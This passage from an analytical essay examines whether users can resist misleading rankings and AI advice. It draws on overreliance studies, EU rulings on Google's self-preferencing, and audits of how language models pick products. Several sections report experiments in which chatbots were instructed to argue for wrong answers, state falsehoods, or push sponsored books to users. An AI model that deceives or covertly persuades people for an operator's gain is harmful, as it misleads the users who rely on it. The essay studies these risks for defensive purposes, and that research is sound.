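Familiarity may not explain the whole difference. Within the American sample, the effect was 19.3% among people who knew the candidates better and 38.7% among the others, but the corresponding difference in India could have been chance. Epstein and Robertson also chose the Indian pages with what they call a limited understanding of the country's politics. The effect rose from 9.5% to 12.3% after a local consultant adjusted the rankings, though this increase may also be chance.

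The mock search engines also applied a much stronger treatment than a feed does. They sorted pages by how strongly each supported one side, and participants had nothing to do but read them. On X, the hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved had initially made up about 11% of what people saw. Epstein and Robertson's ordering shows only what a search company could do. In *Search Engine Agendas*, an early Communications of the ACM report on the experiments, Epstein acknowledged that there was no evidence of a search company trying to manipulate election results this way, and Google denied ever having done so.

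Timing probably matters too, because the search experiments asked for people's votes immediately after they had read the pages. Opinions formed in 15 minutes may not last until election day, especially when friends, opponents and newspapers give people reasons to reconsider. Stray and colleagues make a similar point about other attempts to reduce polarisation, which shifted feelings by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of these were single sessions, and a review raised serious doubts about whether their effects would last.

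Real users often have opinions before they search, but participants in the search experiments were selected for having weak opinions or none. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) notes that most research studies users' biases and ranking bias separately, so it is unclear how they combine. Someone who already dislikes Abbott might skip pages that praise him wherever they rank, or might read only the top result and never learn there was another side.

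The field results don't establish the true size of the effect. The browser extensions changed feeds only on computers, but people do most of their scrolling on phones. An experiment on a few thousand users also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, users' friends would also read different things and so post different things. Politicians and journalists might also write differently if outrage no longer moved their posts up the ranking. Stray and colleagues expect these changes to increase the effect of their rankings, but their experiment couldn't test this.

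## Whether being free to reject a result protects the user

The voters in the search experiments could have read all 30 pages, and nobody made them believe the first few. Karnofsky's tool offers the same freedom, since a driver who dislikes a route can inspect it, ask for another or close the app. If people reliably used this freedom to reject bad results, it would matter much less whether a ranker had a motive to mislead them.

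Users can reject a bad result only if they notice that something may be wrong with it and have the time and means to check it. If the result is acceptable but worse than another, they also have to see the other option, which the display may have left out. For example, a driver can confirm that the motorway leads to the airport without learning that the ring road would have saved fuel.

The cost of a check can be set against its benefit. Checking is worthwhile if

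*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the result is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* is the loss the user would then avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a driver thinks one route in 20 is bad enough to waste 20 minutes, and that a look at the map would catch nine in ten of these. Looking saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 minutes on average, so it is worth a few seconds.

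But *p* is the user's estimate of how often the system is wrong, not the actual rate. A trustworthy appearance lowers that estimate, so users are least likely to check the bad results that look most convincing.

### An ingredient missing from the list

Researchers call it **overreliance** when someone accepts wrong advice from a machine. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) analysed results from 199 people who looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient for three meals in four. For the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most.

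The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so for these meals it left out the one that mattered. Participants could find the missing ingredient in the photo and in the menu they chose their answer from. Most omissions in a real ranking would be harder to spot.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The results on the meals the AI got wrong were:

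| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Designs that make people think first | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | – |

Thinking first helped, but it closed less than half of the gap between people who saw the suggestion immediately and people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence here that deciding first works better than waiting.

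Across all the meals, people with the AI picked the right ingredient about 56% of the time, compared with 42% for people without it. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time, so participants lost some accuracy by rejecting good suggestions as well as by accepting bad ones.

### Explanations that people can check

Karnofsky's tool is supposed to explain its recommendations, which should make its mistakes easier to find. Early experiments were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose the examples so that the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

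People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence classified 89% of the beer reviews correctly, more than either people alone (82%) or the AI alone (84%). Adding an explanation, such as highlighting the words that had influenced the AI, did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

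The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could see those mistakes for themselves. Participants also saw the correct answer after every review, so they had a chance to learn how far to trust the AI.

A highlighted word shows what the AI responded to, but not whether its answer is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested an explanation that people could check. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

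In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path had no detectable effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it made them less likely to accept one in the largest mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort. Solving a small maze takes about as much work as tracing someone else's path through it, but in a large maze tracing is far less work. In their later studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when accuracy earned them more money. Overreliance seems to be partly a choice about where to spend effort, and designers can change how much effort it takes to check an answer.

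*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. Its table of earlier work has 29 entries. In the five where the explanation made checking possible, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but showing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation also worked. The pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known.

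An illegal path through a maze doesn't prove that no legal path exists. Rankings have a similar problem. A driver can confirm that a route reaches the destination by tracing it on a map. But when a planner puts that route first, the ranking also implies that it is better than the others, which the driver can't check without seeing them.

### Assistants that argue for the wrong answer

Users can ask more questions in a conversation with a language model, but the conversation also gives the model more chances to persuade them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that users may take an assistant's reply as definitive, particularly when it agrees with what they already believe.

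*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to reject bad advice from a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then received advice on five of them. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. On the first four of the five questions, the chatbot was either always right or always wrong.

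The third experiment, with 420 students, made the last question a hard test for the advisor. It concerned an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% confident about, and the advisor always argued for the wrong one. Some students discussed the question with the advisor, while others saw only a message stating which answer was correct. Half of the students learned the true answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer at the end:

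| Learned the true answers? | Advisor's earlier record | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a bare message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Students who learned the true answers became much less willing to follow an advisor with a bad record. Students who didn't learn them did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. People were easier to sway when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had little confidence about, and an advisor that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of students who had seen the true answers and 89% of those who hadn't.

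Participants in the first experiment were told that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. They had up to five minutes for each conversation but used an average of 1.2 minutes.

These experiments test how well users resist an advisor that has orders to persuade them. Such an advisor is the opposite of Karnofsky's tool, so the results don't show how a tool would behave. They do complicate his distinction between a program that makes mistakes and one that deceives. In the first experiment, students who had watched an advisor fail every time knew its advice was bad but couldn't tell why. They rated the explanation "it made errors" at 5.7 out of 7 and "someone instructed it to mislead" at 5.9.

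Asking the same assistant further questions may not help much either. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded people's mouse and keyboard activity as they used a chatbot. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 participants answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model into which the researchers had inserted plausible errors. People who accepted few errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified a reply. Some of those who accepted many errors hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still adopted the wrong answer. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish that changing these habits would prevent overreliance.

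### Advice fitted to the investor

Many rankings have no correct order, so users can't protect themselves by looking for a mistake. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied such a case with 240 people in the United States who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The companies were real, but their names were hidden. For each one, participants saw market data and an argument for and against investing.

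The researchers gave the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought. They varied two kinds of personalisation independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. One matched the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality. The other tied its arguments to facts such as the participant's job, income, household and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments followed the same rules in all four combinations.

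When the arguments were fitted to people's circumstances, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the arguments to their personality had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Participants who received the fitted arguments felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and likeability were not detectably higher. An operator that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the effect.

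These people had most of the safeguards a defender of tools could ask for. They had seen all three options and made their own ranking first. They could still consult the company data during the conversation, and they had been told in the instructions that keeping their original ranking was as acceptable as changing it. The AI even reminded them that the decision was theirs.

A change of mind here isn't an error, and a reason that fits someone's circumstances can be a good one. But the AI would have used the same person's job and income to argue for any of the six rankings, so those facts can't explain its recommendation. The experiment also involved no real purchases. Participants' stated likelihood of buying the stock the AI favoured rose by about the same amount with tailored arguments as without them.

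### A familiar route and an unfamiliar treatment

A commuter who gets a strange route to work is in a good position to reject it, because she knows the roads, can see the whole route on one screen, and will find out within the hour how long it takes. But she learns only about the route she drives. If the route planner never shows her the river road, she can't learn from her commutes that it would have been quicker.

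A patient choosing between two treatments has much less information for judging a recommendation. Suppose he thinks one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and that 20 hours of reading medical trials would give him a one in ten chance of finding the mistake. By the earlier formula, the reading is worthwhile only if avoiding the mistake would save him more than 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. He may reasonably decide to trust the recommendation, and he would do the same if it were misleading.

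Waiting for the result may not help him. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on real advice often arrives late or depends on many other things, and sometimes never comes. Even if the patient recovers, he might have recovered sooner on the other treatment. Explanations of medical advice can also be unhelpful. Fok and Weld cite a study of sepsis treatment in which the AI showed which factors had influenced its recommendation, but this neither let clinicians verify the advice nor led to better joint decisions. For a plan that no human can verify, such as Yudkowsky's DNA sequence, *q* is close to zero, and a user who is free to reject the plan can only guess whether he should.

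Whether being free to reject a result protects users depends on what they know, not on whether the subject is roads or medicine. A tourist in Dhaka may have to trust a suggested route, while a patient can check a recommended dose against the leaflet in the box. The comparison is also partly an inference from experiments on mazes, meals and quiz questions, which are simpler than choosing a route or a dose.

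### When people do catch bad results

Defenders of tools can point out that people often override software. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of users correcting a virtual assistant that misunderstands a request. In the experiment with confident students, 79% of those who had seen an advisor fail four times kept their right answer after talking to it. A bare message, which is closer to a tool's report than a conversation is, changed only 17% of answers overall. But these students knew the subject well enough to be confident, and the ones who resisted best had also just seen the advisor make mistakes.

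Conversation can sometimes expose a weak argument. On the earlier questions in that experiment, where students were also fairly confident but didn't learn the true answers, the advisor won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With bare messages, being right gave it no advantage. So talking to an assistant made people easier to persuade overall, but it also helped them somewhat to tell good advice from bad when they already knew something about the question.

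Rejecting more advice isn't always an improvement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance, in which people reject correct AI predictions, as understudied and potentially just as harmful as overreliance. A patient who distrusts every recommendation avoids being misled but loses the benefit of the good recommendations.

Competing sources should help users notice problems. If two planners each put a bad route first 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will do so on 1% of trips. When only one does, a driver who consults both may notice that they disagree. This protection shrinks if both planners learned from similar data and so make the same mistakes. None of these experiments let people compare rival assistants, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to consulting outside sources. The nearest evidence is the beer reviews, where a person and an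 AI of similar accuracy did better together than either did alone.

Better interfaces have the most direct support, but each has worked under particular conditions. Drawing a path through a maze helped when the maze was hard to solve but the path was easy to trace. Making people think first helped when they could judge a meal from a photo. Labeling biased search results reduced the effect of the bias but didn't eliminate it. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer didn't help them find a better one.

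Users can't add most of these protections themselves, because the operator controls the display step, and they may not want them. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants found the designs that made them think first more complex than the ones that showed the suggestion immediately, and the people who liked a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An operator that chose its display by users' ratings might therefore remove the pause that protected them.

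## How operators and sellers steer users through a ranking

An operator that uses ratings to choose its display wants users to be pleased. Many operators also earn more when users pick particular options. They can design a ranking to favor those options, as the shop did with its kettle, without giving the software any aim of its own.

Sellers influence a ranking through their listings. A hotel can't change a travel site's objective or layout, but it writes the description that the ranker reads. An inspector would look for the operator's influence in the code, settings and instructions, and for the seller's in the listings.

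### Google's own shopping results

Google favoured its own service as the kettle shop does, but on a far larger scale. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) announced a €2.42 billion fine over Google's comparison shopping service, which lets people compare prices from many online retailers. In 2008, Google began to place this service at or near the top of its search results in Germany and the United Kingdom, and it later did the same in 11 other European countries. Google ranked rival services with its ordinary algorithms, which included criteria that pushed them down, but exempted its own service from those algorithms. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on page four of the results.

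*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) describes how Google also displayed its own results in boxes with pictures and text, but showed its rivals' results as plain blue links. A fixed rule could do all of this without predicting what shoppers will believe.

The Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries. About 95% of clicks on ordinary results went to the ten on the first page, and about 1% went to the first result on page two. Users could be clicking the higher results partly because they are better, but the Commission also cites evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

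Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. These multiples probably exaggerate the effect of placement, because the growth took years and started from a low base (an internal document from 2006 said that the service's predecessor "simply doesn't work"). The losses at some rival sites are better evidence. After Google demoted them, their traffic suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France, and the Commission found no other explanation. People clearly went to different sites, but traffic figures don't show whether they ended up with worse or more expensive products.

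Google lost its final appeal in September 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that Google's conduct was discriminatory in the circumstances of this market, but said that a dominant company doesn't break competition law merely by treating its own products or services better, a practice known as self-preferencing.

### The ban in the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act replaced this case-by-case test with a general rule for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) traces the rule directly to the Shopping case.

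On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search breaks this rule. According to IT-Online's *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* (2026), the Commission objected that Google's shopping, hotel, transport and sports results appear at the top of the page or with enhanced visuals and filters that rivals don't get. The ban therefore covers how results are displayed as well as their order. The Commission fined Google €460 million for the search violation and gave it 60 days to comply or risk further penalties.

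Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the fine equals 0.13% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that the decision dates the breach to March 2024. The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results. IT-Online reports that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to these summaries and to its AI Mode, and that talks continue.

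Google was considering an appeal in July. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained in Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* that the company was having to remove features that Europeans love, such as instant prices for hotels and flights. He has a point, since a box with live prices is useful to a traveller whoever owns it. But the Commission objected that comparable services lacked the same prominence, and Google could in principle address that by displaying them more prominently.

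The ban protects users from only one kind of steering. Suppose Google gave a rival hotel site a box as prominent as its own, and that site sorted its hotels by commission. Google would have treated both services equally, but travellers using the rival site would still see the hotels that pay it the highest commission at the top.

### Explanations and feeds without profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some count more than others, and how users can change them. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

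A version without profiling couldn't show left-wing users one sequence of articles and right-wing users another, as the simulated polarising feed did. A shop could still put its own kettle first for everybody. Article 27 is more relevant here, because a shop that gives its own products extra weight would have to disclose this if it were a main parameter, though shoppers would have to read the terms and conditions to benefit. Both rules were written for platforms and search engines, and it is less clear how they apply to a chatbot's answer.

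### Paid placement in AI assistants

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its Free and Go plans. The company says the advertisements are clearly labelled and appear below the answer, which ChatGPT generates independently of them (summarised in Chu and Hou, *Incumbent Advantage*, 2026). *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chats a "last resort".

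OpenAI's promise resembles Karnofsky's separation between calculating an answer and displaying it. If OpenAI keeps its promise, an advertiser can buy space on the screen but no influence over the advice above it. A user can't verify this from a single answer, because a paid recommendation may read exactly like an unpaid one. An auditor could ask the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise, though ordinary variation between answers would make a small change hard to detect.

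### What language models recommend

Sellers also try to influence the recommendations that AI assistants make without being paid to. This has become a business called generative engine optimisation, the counterpart of search engine optimisation. Several research teams have measured which features of a listing affect a model's recommendation.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve language models to choose among five invented hotels with randomised features and order. A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points, which suggests that it influences the models' choices more than it usually influences those of human travellers.

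The models chose hotels in second to fifth place 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often than the hotel in first place, so they picked the first hotel about 22% of the time, compared with 20% if order had no effect. Baig and colleagues value this advantage at about $12 a night. Order hardly affected most of the models' choices, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, the advantage was about 26 points, which implies that it picked the first hotel roughly 41% of the time.

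Each model also gave a reason for its choice, but position appeared in at most 0.7% of those reasons. A traveller who relied on the explanation to understand the recommendation would learn that the hotel was cheap and well reviewed, but not that its place in the list had helped it get chosen.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much sellers' claims influence models' choices. They showed models two matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, one claim about popularity offset a 12.9% higher price, about $17 on a $130 product. With Claude Sonnet, the same claim offset only 1.8%. For each of six kinds of text, GPT-4o chose the product with the text at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the premiums the text offset ranged from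 1.6% to 21.4%. An auditor who only counted choices at equal prices would have missed these large differences.

These premiums don't prove that the models chose badly. If many customers really bought a product, that is some evidence of quality, and a person might also pay more for it. The order of the options carries no such information, and the platform controls it rather than the seller. Buecheler and colleagues found that first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that reacted strongly to price, and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. The tests used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, so the exact percentages may not hold for other goods.

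A model may also favour familiar brands. Chu and Hou gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same specifications, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A known name is a reasonable tiebreaker, and the preference was weak, because an invented brand won half the time when its rating was only about 0.075 stars higher.

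Marketing claims, including invented clinical evidence, could also overcome the model's preference for the real brand. When one invented brand used such claims, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands did, it returned to 93.8%. A seller gains from such claims while few others make them, but loses almost all of that gain once everybody does. Sellers can't easily stop, because brands that made no such claims got no recommendations once their competitors had started. Users gain nothing from these competing claims and have to trust a model that treated invented evidence as real.

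These three studies gave the model all the options. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) examined which options AI systems consider in the first place. It counted the cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and repeatedly put 96 questions to four AI systems. The systems never recommended 85.6% of the 4,776 venues, although their answers contained 12,439 mentions, enough to name every venue twice. Venues with more reviews, their own website and listed prices were more likely to appear. A higher star rating wasn't associated with appearing, but among the venues that appeared, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first.

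Any guidebook leaves out most restaurants, so the 85.6% figure alone doesn't show unfairness. It is more worrying that a diner sees three to eight names and can't tell whether the rest were worse or merely had no website. The study is observational, so it can't show that a café would gain recommendations by building a website. Norly, which funded the study, also has a commercial interest in the subject.

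### Whether buyers follow the recommendation

These audits all measure what a model picks, and a person may ignore the model's advice. Models are also a poor guide to how people would react to the same display. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave the same pairs of products to 17 models and 30 people. People were 4 points more likely to choose the product they saw first, and sales cues shifted their choices by 9.9 points. Across order, ratings, prices and cues, some effects on the models exceeded 90 points. The human sample was small, but the gap is too wide to predict shoppers' choices from audits of models.

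Salvi and colleagues measured buyers' choices directly. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a neutral system would lead people to pick one about 20% of the time. The last column shows how many of the books that participants named as promoted really were, counting people who noticed no bias as zero:

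| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, high in the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, first in the row of suggestions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

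Placement had little effect here, perhaps because readers care more about a book's subject than its place on the screen. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which didn't differ significantly among the five models tested. Concealment reduced the sponsor's gain, since the subtle chatbot achieved only half the open one's increase over chance.

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and people in the persuasion groups kept theirs about as often as anyone else. When they learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, so most people who had kept a book still wanted it. The experiment shows how far an operator can redirect choices, but the harm would depend on what the operator promoted. A real operator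 would presumably favour the books with the highest margins rather than a random fifth.

The labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the reported standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels could still be useful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive in conversations about public policy. About a fifth of the people who received this disclosure didn't recall it correctly afterwards. Picking a book differs from changing a view on policy, because a reader may see no reason to avoid a sponsored title that sounds good.

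Outside the laboratory, *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later browsing. It looked at recommendations of brands that a user had shown no recent interest in. Users searched Google for the brand within a week of 7.2% of these recommendations, against 2.9% in comparable earlier weeks. Visits to the brand's own site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and visits to its products on retailers' pages from 0.8% to 1.8%. Similar brands that the answer hadn't named gained very little.

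"Led to" may be too strong, because nobody randomised the recommendations, and a user might have been about to look up that brand anyway. The data also contain no purchases, and both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which runs the measurement service. The order in which an answer named the brands made no reliable difference, which matters for comparison with ranked lists. If this holds up, a seller's main concern with an assistant is whether it names them at all, so the omission of most of Bali's restaurants matters more than the order of the few it mentions.

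### Who the manipulator is

Users can see the same bad recommendation for different reasons, and different people are at fault in each case. Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel with thin walls to a traveller who sleeps badly. The operator might have taken a commission and instructed the model to promote the hotel. The hotel might have claimed an award for quietness that it never won. Or the hotel might have come first in the list that the model read.

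The operator is the clearest manipulator here. It wanted the booking whether or not the traveller had reason to make it, which is enough for manipulation on Klenk's definition, and it hid its interest in the commission. One could also call the model a manipulator, since it chose its arguments for their effect on the traveller. But this does little to settle who is responsible, because a model can't pay compensation, and replacing it may not help, since results were similar with all five models in the e-book experiment. If a different company trained the model, that company may share the blame, because it could have trained the model to refuse instructions like the operator's.

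The hotel that claimed a false award deceived a program, which passed the falsehood on to users. This is like lying to a travel agent who then advises a client in good faith. We would blame the liar for the client's false belief, and blame the agent only for failing to check. The comparison supports penalties for sellers who lie and a duty on operators to verify important claims, which Chu and Hou also recommend. It doesn't support punishing a hotel that truthfully mentions its environmental certificate. If a model gives that certificate too much weight, the hotel has done nothing wrong, and the people who build and run the model have to correct it.

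The advantage of first place was accidental in this case, so nobody manipulated the traveller, just as the programmer who drew a tidy map with faint lines didn't manipulate anyone. The operator can easily test for this advantage by shuffling the list and asking again. If it finds that first place gives hotels a 26-point advantage and leaves it alone because the hotels there pay more, it is in much the same position as the news feed operator who learned why angry headlines worked and kept them.

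An operator can therefore be responsible for steering that it never intended. European competition law already works this way in part. It covers conduct by a dominant company that has the effect of hindering fair competition, and the European Commission didn't need to show that Google meant to mislead shoppers. In 2017 it also made compliance Google's "sole responsibility" and let the company decide how to comply.

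It is practical to start with the operator even when a seller is to blame, because the operator can read the instructions, listings and logs, while the traveller sees one recommendation and the seller sees only its own bookings. A rule that punished only proven manipulators would give operators a reason not to look for manipulation. A duty to test the ranking and correct any problems found would apply whether the thin-walled hotel was recommended because of a bribe, a lie or its place in a list.
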